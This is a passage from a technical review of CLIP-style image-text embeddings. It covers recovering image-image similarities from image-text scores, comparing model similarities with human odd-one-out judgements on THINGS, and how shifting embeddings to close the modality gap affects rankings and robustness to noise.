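|---|---|---|---|
| Photo to photo, 15 datasets | ViT-B/32 | 39.2 | 41.2 |
| | ViT-L/14 | 52.0 | 55.3 |
| Caption to caption, 3 datasets | ViT-B/32 | 37.7 | 40.6 |
| | ViT-L/14 | 38.2 | 41.3 |
| Zero-shot classification, 11 datasets | ViT-B/32 | 61.9 | 56.4 |
| | ViT-L/14 | 72.2 | 68.4 |

Classification, which normally compares an image with texts, serves as a control. Inverting the image turns this into a comparison of text with text, and accuracy falls, so inversion doesn't simply produce better embeddings. In another control, on five datasets, inverting only the query raised the retrieval score from 38.5 to 40.2, but inverting the collection as well lowered it to 37.7.

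Mistretta and colleagues also tried SLIP, a model trained with an added loss that pulls together the embeddings of two altered versions of the same photo. Inversion barely helped, raising the average from 35.1 to 35.3 for one model and from 36.7 to 37.1 for a larger one. This supports their explanation, because the benefit almost disappears when training acts directly on pairs of images.

Their simplest test started with 25,000 photos of cats and dogs. They removed photos until the phrases "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a cat" separated the rest perfectly, then used each remaining dog photo to search the remaining photos. On average, only 73.2% of the top R results were dogs, where R is the number of dogs in the collection. Perfect image-text rankings for two phrases therefore don't guarantee good image-image rankings. But two phrases test only two directions in a space of several hundred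 dimensions, whereas CLIP's training data contain millions of different captions.

### A third word removes the freedom

Herzog and Wang reply that the argument for misalignment considers too few embeddings. Adding "banana" at (0, 1) to the two-dimensional example shows why. In the first arrangement, "bear" is more similar to "pig" (cosine 0.84) than to "banana" (0.28). The change that produced the second arrangement moves "banana" to (0, 2.14), which makes "bear" more similar to "banana" (0.60) than to "pig" (0.28).

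But CLIP scales every embedding to length 1, so a vector of length 2.14 can't occur. Shortening it to (0, 1) lowers its dot product with the bear photo from 0.60 to 0.28, so the image-text scores no longer match.

No other change works either. Suppose a matrix B changes the words of the first arrangement, and let M be the symmetric matrix BᵀB, with entries m₁₁, m₁₂ and m₂₂. The three words keep length 1 only if

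$$0.9216\,m_{11}+0.5376\,m_{12}+0.0784\,m_{22}=1$$

$$0.9216\,m_{11}-0.5376\,m_{12}+0.0784\,m_{22}=1$$

$$m_{22}=1$$

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives m₁₂ = 0. The third then gives m₁₁ = 1, so M is the identity matrix and B can only rotate or reflect the words. Without "banana", there are two equations for three unknowns, which is why the second arrangement was possible.

### Recovering image-image similarities

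Herzog and Wang extend this to any number of dimensions d. Put the embeddings of N images in the rows of a matrix X_I and those of N texts in the rows of X_T. The table of all image-text cosines is S = X_T X_Iᵀ. Its singular value decomposition, a standard way of factoring a matrix, is

$$S=U\Sigma V^\top$$

where V has one row vᵢ for each image and d columns. If the images span all d dimensions, and the texts do too, the columns of V span the same space as those of X_I. It follows that X_I = VC for some unknown d × d matrix C. The image-image cosines are then

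$$X_IX_I^\top=VQV^\top,\qquad Q=CC^\top$$

Only Q is unknown. Each image has a cosine of 1 with itself, which gives one linear equation per image:

$$v_i^\top Qv_i=1$$

Solving these equations for Q gives every image-image cosine without using the image embeddings themselves. The same steps recover text-text cosines.

Since Q is symmetric, it has d(d + 1)/2 unknown entries. For d = 512, that is 131,328, so the calculation needs at least that many images, each giving one equation. Herzog and Wang require only that N be much larger than d, which isn't enough. The 25,000 cat and dog photos outnumber the dimensions by almost 49 to 1 but provide less than a fifth of the equations needed. CLIP's 400 million training pairs provide about 3,000 equations per unknown.

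Herzog and Wang also give a shorter version, in which the text embeddings are already known and 512 of them determine each image embedding. Those 512 must be linearly independent, and distinct embeddings may not be. This version also holds the text embeddings fixed, whereas the argument for misalignment changes image and text embeddings together. Herzog and Wang acknowledge that such fixed points don't exist, and their longer derivation doesn't need them.

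Even 131,328 images are enough only if their equations are independent. In *Canonicalizing Multimodal Contrastive Representation Learning*, Gupta, Kansal and colleagues (2026) require that the zero matrix be the only symmetric matrix M for which xᵀMx = 0 for every image embedding x. When this holds, two models of the same dimension with exactly the same image-text cosines can differ only by a rotation or reflection, so all their within-modality cosines agree.

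### Which directions should count

The derivation shows that similarities within a modality can follow from those between modalities, but not that they are useful. To test whether they are useful, Herzog and Wang repeated the search through cat and dog photos with DINOv2 and DINOv3, two image encoders trained on images without captions. CLIP scored 87.1, DINOv2 81.8 and DINOv3 84.3. CLIP may therefore fall short of 100 for reasons other than its lack of an image-image loss.

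Their explanation is that the task is ambiguous. A photo of a dog on a sofa resembles both other dogs and a cat on a sofa, and the query alone doesn't show which resemblance matters. Labelled examples can show this. CLIP's image embeddings gave 84.2% accuracy with one labelled photo of each animal and 99.7% with 16 of each.

Herzog and Wang then changed which directions count towards the similarity. They embedded "a photo of" followed by each ImageNet class name, found the main directions along which these texts differ, and kept half as many directions as the space has dimensions. They projected the image embeddings onto these axes and compared them there. The encoders stayed frozen, and the comparison was still between images. Herzog and Wang report these average scores for photo-to-photo search on 13 datasets:

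| Model | Image-image loss in training | All directions | Inverted query | Class-name axes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | No | 41.6 | 42.9 | 49.0 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | No | 53.7 | 57.0 | 61.3 |
| SigLIP | No | 57.2 | 60.0 | 62.8 |
| SLIP | Yes | 35.6 | 35.7 | 39.4 |
| SigLIP2 | Yes | 58.6 | – | 64.4 |

Class-name axes gave better averages than inversion and don't need its slow optimisation. They helped SigLIP2 as much as SigLIP, although only SigLIP2 has an image-image loss, so the gain doesn't depend on that loss being absent. Herzog and Wang suggest that inversion helps in a similar way, by reducing a photo to something like a single word. This doesn't explain why inversion barely changes SLIP's score when class-name axes raise it by 3.8 points.

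The best axes depend on the task. On a set of driving photos, class-name axes lowered the score by 2.3 points for finding photos with the same weather and by 1.0 point for matching the time of day. If the task is to match the time of day, a photo of a bear at night may rightly be closer to a photo of a pig at night than to one of a bear at noon.

Linear discriminant analysis uses labelled photos to choose axes for a particular dataset, giving less weight to directions along which photos of the same class vary a lot. With 16 labelled photos per class, it raised CLIP's average accuracy on 11 datasets to 79.5%, from 73.5% when each photo was assigned to the nearest class average.

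CLIP compares less favourably with DINOv2 here than on cats and dogs. When each class was represented by the average embedding of 16 photos, SigLIP reached 82.5%, DINOv2 78.2% and CLIP 73.5%. With one photo per class, DINOv2 was ahead of both. Image-text training can therefore produce very good image embeddings, but CLIP's are not the best evidence of it. The models were trained on different data, so these results can't isolate the effect of the loss.

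Magistri, Goswami and colleagues (2026) defend the misalignment hypothesis in *IsoCLIP* but arrive at a similar remedy. They examined the linear projections at the end of CLIP's two encoders, W_I for images and W_T for texts, whose product W_Iᵀ W_T determines how image and text features combine in a cross-modal score. They worked out that the loss pulls an image's embedding towards its caption and includes a term that only keeps the embedding's length fixed, but has no term that pulls it towards other images. The loss therefore doesn't pull two bear photos together directly, though it could still do so indirectly through similar captions.

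Some directions pass through the product much more strongly or weakly than others. Magistri and colleagues removed these extremes and kept the middle range, where the strengths are nearly equal. On 13 datasets, this raised CLIP ViT-B/16's photo-to-photo score from 46.3 to 52.8, compared with 49.4 for inversion. Caption-to-caption search also improved, from 37.3 to 41.2, but text-to-image search got worse. The removed directions therefore hurt comparisons within one modality but help text-to-image search, which fits Herzog and Wang's view that the task determines which directions should count.

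### How far the recovery applies to real models

CLIP scales every embedding to unit length, and its training set is large enough. But recovering the similarities within one modality also requires exact image-text cosines. The loss doesn't fix the overall level of these cosines, and no real model reaches the ideal scores.

The condition that Gupta and colleagues add can also fail, however many images there are. Suppose all images have the same value in one entry, where all texts have zero, and all texts have the same value in another entry, where all images have zero. Suppose also that the square of each shared value starts at 0.5, then rises to 0.6 for images and falls to 0.375 for texts, with the remaining entries rescaled so that every vector still has length 1. The two rescalings cancel, so all image-text cosines stay the same. But the cosine between the texts "bear" and "pig" would fall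 from 0.80 to 0.75, and the cosine between "bear" and "banana" from 0.70 to 0.625.

This freedom changes similarity values but can't reverse their order within a triplet, because every text-text cosine c becomes 1.25c − 0.25, which increases with c. CLIP's embeddings roughly resemble the example, since random pairs within each modality have an average cosine of about 0.5 and so share a large common component. The size of that component varies between individual images and texts, so the freedom isn't exact in practice, but the equations are still nearly dependent and determine the similarity values poorly.

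Small errors in the scores can also grow during recovery. In the first two-dimensional arrangement, the bear photo's second entry is the difference between its cosines with "bear" and "pig", divided by 0.56. If the cosines are 0.946 and 0.590 instead of 0.936 and 0.600, the entry comes out as 0.636 instead of 0.600. Errors of 0.01 in the cosines become an error of 0.036 in the entry because the two words' second entries differ by only 0.56. Adding "banana" would help, since the photo's cosine with it gives the second entry directly. In a real model, errors grow in the same way for images in directions where captions hardly vary, and for texts in directions where images hardly vary. Unlike the shared rescaling, these errors can flip a triplet with a small margin.

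Comparing independently trained models can show how much of this freedom remains in practice. Gupta and colleagues compared OpenAI's CLIP with a CLIP model trained on other data, SigLIP, and FLAVA, another image-text model. They subtracted each model's average embedding, found the rotation or reflection that best mapped one model's image embeddings onto the other's, and added the second model's average back. The cosine between the two models' embeddings of the same photo rose from near zero to between 0.8 and 0.9. The same transformation also brought their text embeddings much closer together, although it had been fitted without any text.

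This is good evidence against large arbitrary distortions. If training allowed any matrix A to transform the image embeddings, the text embeddings would need the inverse transpose of A, which equals A only if A is a rotation or reflection. But the match is far from exact. Two unit vectors with a cosine of 0.9 are 0.45 apart, and a displacement of 0.125 can be enough to flip a triplet with a margin of 0.10. Part of the high cosine also comes from the restored average, which all the second model's embeddings share.

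Gupta and colleagues measured how well the embeddings matched after rotation and whether they retrieved the right class. They did not test whether models agree on which of two items is nearer to a third. Their results make it likely that "bear" stays nearer to "pig" than to "banana" across training runs when the margin is large. The results are much weaker evidence for close comparisons, such as whether "dog" is nearer to "pig" or to "guide dog", where the cosines in one CLIP model differ by less than 0.04.

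## Comparison with human judgements of similarity

Two models can group things in the same way and still both differ from people. Psychologists can find out how people group things by showing someone three pictures and asking which is the odd one out.

### The odd-one-out task

Someone who sees a bear, a pig and a banana and picks the banana as the odd one out has judged the bear and the pig to be the most similar pair. The task doesn't ask for ratings, so people don't need to agree on what "7 out of 10" means.

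To find a model's choice, the researcher computes the cosine between each pair of the three image embeddings and counts the picture outside the closest pair as the odd one out. If the cosines are 0.80 for bear and pig, 0.70 for bear and banana, and 0.68 for pig and banana, the odd one out is the banana. This result requires two triplet orders to hold: "bear" must be nearer to "pig" than to "banana", and "pig" must be nearer to "bear" than to "banana".

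Most of this research uses THINGS, a collection of photos of everyday objects. *Improving neural network representations using human similarity judgments* (Muttenthaler, Linhardt and colleagues, 2023) used 4.7 million odd-one-out responses that 12,340 people gave to photos of 1,854 objects.

Random guessing matches people's choices 33.3% of the time. The upper limit is well below 100%, because people disagree. Almost everyone would separate a candelabra from a cat and a dog, but a knife, a table and a candelabra have no obvious odd one out. If 60% of people choose the knife, a model that always chooses the knife matches people's choices 60% of the time, and no model can do better on that triplet. *Human Alignment of Neural Network Representations* (Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues, 2022) gives a ceiling of 67.2% for THINGS, based on 1,000 random triplets with 25 responses each. A score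 of 50% is therefore about halfway between guessing and the best possible result.

### Image-text models against image-only models

The 2022 study compared CLIP and other image-text models with many image-only models. *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2024), from an overlapping team, added SigLIP and DINOv2. The table gives the percentage of human choices that some of these models matched, first with plain cosine similarity and then after a linear transform fitted to human choices.

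| Image encoder | Training data | Plain cosine | After a linear transform |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | Images with text | 46.7 | 60.6 |
| CLIP ResNet-50 | Images with text | 52.8 | 59.9 |
| SigLIP ViT-B | Images with text | 43.2 | 61.5 |
| ResNet-50 classifier | ImageNet photos with class labels | 51.0 | 56.1 |
| SimCLR ResNet-50 | ImageNet photos alone | 47.3 | 56.4 |
| DINOv2 ViT-B | Images alone | 51.2 | 60.5 |

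When similarity is measured with plain cosines, image-text models have no clear lead, and CLIP ViT-L/14 does worse than an ordinary ImageNet classifier. This may be partly because the 2022 study tried two layers of each classifier and reported the better one. Among the image-text models, those with higher ImageNet accuracy tended to match fewer human choices.

Muttenthaler and colleagues separately examined the triplets on which a statistical model of the human responses predicted near-unanimous choices. The image-text models made almost no errors on these, while ImageNet models made many. In the running example, CLIP would therefore very probably pick the banana, and its low overall score must come mostly from triplets on which people disagree more.

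After the transform, the image-text models do clearly better than those trained on ImageNet. Captions may not be the reason, since the image-text models were also trained on far more varied pictures. DINOv2, which was trained without captions, reaches 60.5%, and in the 2022 study a classifier trained on about three billion labelled images did as well as the image-text models.

### Why a linear transform raises agreement

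The transform multiplies every embedding x by the same matrix W, so the similarity of two images becomes (Wx) · (Wx′). W can stretch, shrink, rotate and mix the directions of the space, but it can't add information that the embedding lacks.

An invented example with two entries shows the effect. The first entry is positive for animals, and the second is positive for things people eat:

| | Animal | Food |
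|---|---|---|
| Bear | 0.6 | −0.8 |
| Pig | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Banana | −0.6 | 0.8 |

The cosine is −0.28 for bear and pig, 0.28 for pig and banana, and −1 for bear and banana. The pig and the banana are the closest pair, so the bear is the odd one out. If W doubles the first entry, the three similarities become 0.80, −0.80 and −2.08, and the banana becomes the odd one out. The embeddings already contained the distinction between animals and fruit, but plain cosine gave it too little weight.

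To find W, the researchers turn the similarities into probabilities. With s for similarity and b, p and n for bear, pig and banana, the probability of choosing the banana is

$$P(\text{banana})=\frac{e^{s_{bp}}}{e^{s_{bp}}+e^{s_{bn}}+e^{s_{pn}}}$$

Training adjusts W to raise the probability of the choices people made. In the example, doubling the first entry raises the probability of "banana" from 0.31 to 0.79.

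For CLIP ViT-L/14, W contains almost 590,000 numbers, enough to overfit to 1,854 photos. When testing it on triplets, the researchers therefore used only objects they had left out of the fitting. They also tested it on judgements from a different task, in which people arranged pictures on a screen so that similar ones lay close together. On one set of these judgements, W raised the rank correlation between CLIP's similarities and people's from 0.36 to 0.73, which would not have happened if it had only memorised the THINGS choices.

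Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, offer evidence on why the original weights are wrong. They broke down each of 162 vision models' similarities into 50 dimensions and measured how often each dimension recurred in other models. The widely shared dimensions mostly represented recognisable concepts, such as animals or food, but raters could not interpret 78% of the least shared ones.

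The more widely shared half of a model's dimensions matched 42% of human choices in THINGS, and the other half matched 37%. But how widely a dimension was shared had almost no correlation with how much it contributed to the model's own similarities, so plain similarity gives no extra weight to the dimensions that resemble human concepts. Herzog and Wang's class-name axes, which improved photo search without changing the encoder, also take advantage of this lack of weighting.

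### Retraining on human choices

A linear transform leaves the encoder unchanged, but in the 2024 paper, published in *Nature* in 2025, Muttenthaler and colleagues retrained the encoders themselves, using a method called AligNet. They first fitted a linear transform to a large SigLIP model to match the THINGS choices. With this model, they grouped ImageNet photos into clusters, drew triplets with two photos from one cluster and one from another, and recorded how strongly the model's output favoured each choice. They then trained other encoders to reproduce these outputs.

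Retraining raised SigLIP ViT-B from 43.2% to 62.5% on THINGS, only one point more than a linear transform achieved. When the researchers repeated the procedure with a SigLIP teacher that had not learned from human choices, the score reached only 46.4%. The gain therefore comes from the human data, and most of it requires no change to what the encoder extracts from a picture.

The researchers also collected Levels, a new set of odd-one-out choices from 473 people, to separate broad distinctions from fine ones. Some triplets showed three different categories, like the bear, the pig and the banana, while others showed three members of one category, such as three dogs.

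On the broad triplets, the original models matched between 36% and 57% of the majority choices, and the retrained models matched between 66% and 69%. Individual people matched the majority of the others 62% of the time, less often than the retrained models did. On the fine triplets, the retrained models matched 59% to 63%, below the human figure of 66%.

Older ratings of pairs of pictures show the same imbalance. For SigLIP ViT-B, retraining raised the correlation with people's ratings from 0.39 to 0.71 across broad categories, but only from 0.33 to 0.48 within single categories. Within categories, the correlation clearly improved for animals and cars but not for fruit, furniture or vegetables. The researchers suspect that THINGS has too few examples of those three. This retraining may therefore help a model place "bear" relative to "pig" but do little for "banana" relative to "apple".

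### Weaker agreement on words

THINGS contains comparisons of pictures, so its results apply only to image encoders. *Aligned Machine* (Li, Groos and Bent, 2026) also tested words, and pairs of a word and a picture. Its 115 participants saw two pairs at a time, for instance bear and ladder against pig and river, and chose the pair whose members were more alike. Random guessing scores 50% on this task.

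Four CLIP models and one SigLIP model matched human judgements on 59% to 64% of the comparisons between pairs of images, and on 52% to 56% when each pair combined an image and a word. Agreement was lowest for pairs of words, where some models fell below 50%.

These figures should be treated with caution because the participants hardly agreed with one another. When exactly two people judged the same comparison, they gave the same answer 52.8% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.056. Li and colleagues had paired the words at random, so participants often had to choose between two pairs whose items were unrelated. The image-text comparisons also averaged fewer than 1.4 judgements each, compared with more than nine for the other two kinds, so noise in the human answers may explain part of their lower score.

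Models trained only on text agreed with people on 57% to 69% of the same comparisons, so noise can't explain the poor result for words. In *Ad hoc conceptual pacts generalize to undiscussed objects* (2025), which compared pairs of longer descriptions, CLIP's text embeddings matched 64.8% of human votes, while OpenAI's text-only Ada embeddings matched 83.6%. A low similarity between two words in CLIP is thus weaker evidence about human judgement than a low similarity in a good text model.

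*What Makes Linguistic Representations Good Models of High-Level Visual Perception* (2026) reports that embeddings of written captions matched people's similarity judgements of images more closely than features computed from the images did.

### Similar in what respect?

All these scores rest on the assumption that two things have a single degree of similarity. Philosophers and psychologists challenged that assumption long before CLIP. In "Seven Strictures on Similarity" (1972), the philosopher Nelson Goodman argued that similarity has no fixed meaning until someone specifies the respect in which things are alike. A pig, for example, is like a bear in that both are animals, and like a banana in that both are food.

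The psychologist Amos Tversky objected in 1977 to treating similarity as closeness in a space. He pointed to evidence that people's judgements of similarity change with context and can be asymmetric, so A may seem more like B than B does like A. The cosine similarity between two embeddings, however, is the same in both directions and doesn't change when a third picture is added.

Robert Nosofsky showed in 1986 that a spatial model could still fit human judgements well if context changed the weight of each dimension. In the two-entry example, a photo of a deer might double the weight of "animal" and make the banana the odd one out, while a photo of a breakfast table might leave "food" with the larger weight and make the bear the odd one out. The embeddings themselves don't change in either case. Reweighting answers the objection about context, but similarity is still symmetric under any fixed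 set of weights.

Born, Neuhäuser and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to image encoders in *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment*. They used an existing dataset in which people saw a central picture surrounded by eight others and picked the two most similar to it. They turned each response into six triplets, each containing the two chosen pictures and one of the six rejected ones. They treated the rejected picture as the odd one out and the central picture as the context.

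Their model first applies an ordinary linear transform, the same in every context. A small network then turns the embedding of the context picture c into a matrix A, and the similarity of pictures i and j is

$$s_{ij\mid c}=\tilde x_i^{\top}A_c\,\tilde x_j$$

where x̃ is a transformed embedding of length 1. If A is the identity matrix, this is the cosine. Otherwise A gives more weight to some directions than to others. In one example, the three pictures show a dog, a canoe and a horse pulling a cart. Without context, the model groups the two vehicles and rejects the dog. When the context is a deer, it groups the two pictures with animals and rejects the canoe, as people did.

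On about 126,000 test trials, SigLIP matched 47.1% of human choices with plain cosines, 58.2% with the fixed transform and 68.2% with context. For the AligNet version of SigLIP, the figures were 57.1%, 59.5% and 68.5%. Context added 7 to 10 percentage points over the fixed transform for all six encoders, so it still helped after retraining on context-free choices.

The way Born and colleagues built the triplets makes this gain hard to interpret. People picked the two pictures most like the central picture, which served as the context, and never compared the three with each other. A model could therefore do well by rejecting the picture least like the context, without reweighting any comparison among the three. The published results don't include that rule as a baseline. The method also assumes that two pictures chosen for their likeness to a third are like each other. This assumption can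 fail, as with the pig, which resembles the bear and the banana in different ways.

Wang, Nitzan and colleagues (2026), in *The Many Senses of Visual Similarity*, avoided this problem by stating in words which aspect of the images to compare. They generated more than 24,000 triplets of images and collected about a million votes on which image was the odd one out in pose, lighting, background or some other aspect. In a typical triplet of golden retrievers, one dog is lying down, another is under an overcast sky and the third is standing in front of autumn trees. Each image is the odd one out in one aspect, so a measure that gives each pair of images a single score can't identify the correct image for all three aspects.

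Two randomly chosen people agreed 67.5% of the time. DreamSim, a measure trained on human judgements of overall similarity, matched people's judgements 50.5% of the time. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was given the name of the aspect, matched them 58.4% of the time. Wang and colleagues then fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-Embedding, a recent embedding model that accepts instructions, and came within 2.8 points of the human figure. The fine-tuned model still didn't fully separate the aspects. When instructed to compare only the number of objects, it rated a pair of ducks as more similar to another pair of ducks than to pairs of other things.

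### What a matching choice leaves open

The THINGS triplets are random, so most of them combine objects as different as a bear, a banana and a ladder. High agreement with human choices therefore shows mainly that a model gets broad categories right, much as a low violation count does for WordNet. It shows little about close neighbours, because two embedding spaces can have almost the same score and mostly different nearest neighbours. In the 2023 study, Muttenthaler and colleagues fitted two linear transforms to CLIP ViT-L/14, one of which included a penalty for disturbing local structure. The two matched human choices almost equally often, at 60.1% and 60.0%, but the transform with the penalty preserved the nearest neighbour of 76.3% of ImageNet photos, while the other preserved only 12.2%.

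The score also ignores margins. A model gets full credit for choosing the banana as the odd one out whether the bear-pig cosine exceeds the next highest by 0.10 or by 0.001. Since the researchers tested each model on unaltered photos, we can't tell from their results which choices would stay the same if the vectors or the pictures changed.

A matching choice also doesn't show that the model used the same reasons as people. The model might group the bear and the pig because their photos have similar backgrounds, and the score alone can't rule this out because THINGS uses one photo per object for these judgements.

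Agreement on odd-one-out choices doesn't guarantee agreement on other tasks, either. In *Evaluating alignment between humans and neural network representations in image-based learning tasks*, Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2023) asked 91 people to sort THINGS photos into two groups by a hidden rule, such as whether the photo showed an animal. Participants saw 120 different photos and learned from feedback after each one. The researchers gave the same feedback to a linear classifier that used a model's embeddings, and compared its predictions with the participants' choices.

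Of 86 sets of embeddings, the seven that best predicted people's choices all came from CLIP models. CLIP had no such lead when plain cosines were used to predict odd-one-out choices. The classifier learns its own weights for the task, which may be why CLIP does so much better here. The researchers also tried three sets of models that others had adjusted to resemble human judgement or attention more closely, including one with the neighbour-preserving transform. None consistently predicted people's choices better than the original models.

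## Moving image and text embeddings closer together or further apart

The comparisons with human judgement used unmodified embeddings. A simple way to perturb embeddings is to add the same vector to all the text embeddings or all the image embeddings. Researchers have done this mostly to close the modality gap, the separation between image and text embeddings. Whether category structure survives depends on the direction of the shift and on whether the embeddings are rescaled to length 1 afterwards.

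### Why images and texts occupy separate regions

In 2022, Liang and colleagues found the gap in models that pair text with photos, videos, medical images or amino-acid sequences, and also in models with random weights. An untrained network maps all its inputs into a narrow cone. The average cosine between two embeddings was 0.72 for an untrained image transformer and 0.67 for an untrained text transformer. Each of 25 random sets of weights produced a different cone, so the embeddings from two encoders normally start in separate cones.

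Training does not bring the image and text embeddings together. Liang and colleagues trained CLIP models from scratch on COCO, a dataset of photos with human-written captions. With the usual initialization, the gap between image and text embeddings grew from 1.19 to 1.30. When they first rotated the text embeddings onto the image embeddings, it grew from 0.04 to 0.75. The separate starting clusters therefore affect the size of the gap, but training produces a gap even without them.

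Mager and colleagues attribute this to low temperatures. When a wrong caption has a higher cosine with an image than the right one does, and the temperature τ is low, the loss for that image is roughly the difference between the two cosines divided by τ. At a temperature of 0.01, a difference of 0.05 gives a loss of about 5. If the encoders can't correct the order, they can still reduce the loss by making the image's cosines with all the captions more similar, and packing the captions into a tight cluster far from the image does this. To test the idea, Mager and colleagues gave two image encoders identical starting weights and trained them on differently altered copies of the same handwritten digits. The gap was 0.75 at a temperature of 0.01 and 0.07 at 0.09.

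Schrodi, Hoffmann and colleagues (2024), in *Two Effects, One Trigger*, attribute the gap between image and text embeddings to captions containing less information than images. A photo may show a bear, a river and an overcast sky while its caption mentions only the bear. The image doesn't show which details the caption mentions, so the image encoder can't match the caption's embedding exactly. In an artificial dataset of coloured and distorted digits, the gap shrank as the captions included more of each picture's attributes. It closed when they included all of them, even though the model started with a large gap. With real photos, cutting the captions to a half or a quarter of their length widened the gap.

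These explanations are compatible. The altered digits differed in rotation, cropping and noise, so Mager and colleagues' encoders couldn't match every pair exactly either. When Schrodi and colleagues trained two identical image encoders on identical images, the gap after training was 0.06, compared with 0.27 when they cropped one image in 50% of the pairs. The gap seems to last only when the temperature is low and the encoders can't match every pair perfectly.

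Chowers and colleagues dispute the role of captions with a small example in which two images share one caption. They conclude that the loss is lowest only when all three vectors coincide, but their derivative omits one of two identical terms. With both terms included, the loss depends only on the difference between the caption's distances to the two images. Any arrangement with equal distances is then optimal, with or without a gap, so the example doesn't settle the question.

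### How a gap can become orthogonal to both modalities

Chowers and colleagues offer their own account of how the gap develops during training. The loss pulls each text towards its own image and pushes it away from images in general. The strength of the push depends on S, the probability of that text given each image, summed over all the images in the batch.

At the start, the images form one tight cluster and the texts another. A text slightly nearer to the images than the other texts receives more probability from every image, so its S is above 1. The push is then stronger than the pull, and the text moves away from the images. A text slightly further away has an S below 1 and moves toward them. The text cluster therefore flattens along the gap, and the image cluster does the same.

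Now suppose the clusters are completely flat in some direction v, so every image has the same coordinate a along v and every text has the same coordinate b. The net pull on a text along v is proportional to

$$(a-b)-\frac{1+S}{2}(a-b)=\frac{1-S}{2}(a-b)$$

When S is 1 for every text, this is zero, and the same holds for images. Training then leaves the distance a − b unchanged and aligns the pairs in all other directions. In the end, each image embedding equals its text embedding plus one shared gap vector. This vector is orthogonal to every difference between two texts and every difference between two images.

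The proof treats embeddings as free vectors and assumes that S stays at 1 once the clusters are flat. In simulations, S approached 1 late in training. But when Chowers and colleagues started with flat clusters and uneven values of S, the gap closed completely, so flatness alone doesn't preserve the gap.

Real models fit this theory only partly. Sharma and Saxena (2026) examined 23 combinations of encoder and dataset in *One Geometry, Different Outcomes*. The direction of greatest variance across the image and text embeddings combined accounted for 94.4% to 99.9% of the squared distance between the mean image and the mean text. Individual pairs are much less uniform. In *Closing the Modality Gap Aligns Group-Wise Semantics*, Grassucci, Cicchetti and colleagues (2026) trained a CLIP-type model on COCO. Its gap was 0.47, but its matching pairs were 1.15 apart on average. The shared gap vector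 therefore explains only about a sixth of the mean squared distance between an image and its caption, whereas it would explain all of that distance if the theory held exactly.

### A shift that leaves every nearest text in place

Suppose all texts have the same coordinate along v, so that v · y = c for every text embedding y. Move all of them by αv, where α is any number. For an image x, the squared distance to a text becomes

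$$\|x-(y+\alpha v)\|^2=\|x-y\|^2+\left(-2\alpha\,v\cdot x+2\alpha c+\alpha^2\|v\|^2\right)$$

The part in brackets is the same for every text, so the text nearest to a photo stays the nearest. A photo that was nearer to "a photo of a bear" than to "a photo of a pig" remains so, however far the text embeddings move.

Rescaling the texts to length 1 doesn't change this, because they all have the same length after the move, so every cosine is divided by the same number. The guarantee covers choosing a text for a given image. For choosing an image for a given text, all images must also have the same coordinate along v.

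If the texts differ along v, rescaling can reverse the order. In this invented example, v has length 1, the photo's coordinate along it is −0.2, and both texts move by −0.5v:

| | "bear" | "pig" |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinate along v | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Cosine with the photo before the move | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Dot product with the photo after the move | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Length after the move | 0.92 | 0.81 |
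| Cosine with the photo after rescaling | 0.43 | 0.47 |

The move adds 0.1 to both dot products, so "bear" still leads by 0.02. Shifting all the texts by the same vector preserves this lead, whatever the vector's direction. But "pig" has lost more of its length, so dividing by the length raises its score more and puts it first. Straight-line distance also puts "pig" first, even without rescaling. In general, the text that was nearest stays nearer than another if the size of the shift times the difference between their coordinates is smaller than the margin. Here the product is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10, which exceeds the margin of 0.02.

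CLIP's gap vector isn't exactly orthogonal to the texts, so Chowers and colleagues subtract the part that lies along directions in which the texts vary. This works well with few texts. The ten class descriptions of CIFAR-10, a set of small photos, vary in at most nine directions, but ImageNet's thousand descriptions can vary in all 512 directions of a typical CLIP space, which would leave no direction to shift along. In such cases, they ignore the directions in which the texts vary least, which permits a larger shift but gives up the guarantee.

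Schrodi and colleagues show that similarity values can change a lot while their order barely changes. They averaged text embeddings to get one vector for each concept, did the same with image embeddings, and compared the two on photos labelled with a noun and an adjective. Shifting the text vectors by the gap vector raised the average cosine between the text and image vectors from 0.39 to 0.86, while accuracy at choosing the right adjective went from 19.74% to 19.70%.

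### Noise, quantisation and rephrasing

An orthogonal shift leaves the ranking unchanged but can make the nearest text more stable under noise. Let m be the midpoint between the embeddings b of "bear" and p of "pig". For a photo x, the margin is (x − m) · (b − p). If noise adds a small random vector to b − p, the margin changes by the dot product of that vector with x − m. This change tends to be larger when the photo is further from the texts. Closing the gap with an orthogonal shift shortens x − m without changing the margin.

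For example, a photo might be 1.2 from the midpoint with a margin of 0.02. If noise has a standard deviation of 0.015 in every direction, the margin varies with a standard deviation of 0.018, and the order flips about 13% of the time. Closing an orthogonal gap of 0.82 reduces the distance to 0.88 and the chance of a flip to about 6%.

Chowers and colleagues tested this on several image-text models, using image classification and multiple-choice questions about pictures. They added random noise to the text embeddings 100 times and counted how often each image kept the same nearest text. Closing the gap between image and text embeddings made the nearest text more stable, and widening the gap had the opposite effect. Accuracy without noise didn't change. They found the same pattern with several other kinds of noise, provided the noise was independent across the entries of each embedding.

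The benefit depends on measuring similarity by distance or cosine. Shifting all the text embeddings adds the same number to every dot product, with or without noise. A search system that ranks texts by dot product without rescaling the embeddings would therefore be no more stable after the shift.

Quantisation, which saves space by storing each number with fewer possible values, is a practical source of noise. Chowers and colleagues rounded each entry to one of a fixed number of levels between −3 and 3, and again the nearest text was more stable when they had closed the gap first. This rounding is harsh because a typical entry in a 512-number vector of length 1 is only about 0.04, so most of the levels go unused. Rounding also shifted the embeddings on average, and the method worked best when the gap was smallest after rounding rather than before.

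In their third test, they swapped each correct answer to the multiple-choice questions for another accepted one and drew new wrong answers at random. They measured accuracy instead of stability because the new wrong answers were entirely different texts. Accuracy on the new answers rose as the gap closed, while accuracy on the original ones stayed the same.

The theory doesn't explain this gain. Unlike independent noise, rephrasing moves many texts in similar directions, and Chowers and colleagues found that it causes little variation along the gap. Some of the new answers must still have different coordinates along the shift, because otherwise moving them couldn't change their ranking or the accuracy. The gain may depend on how they happen to differ in this dataset.

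### Why closing the gap helps some tasks and hurts others

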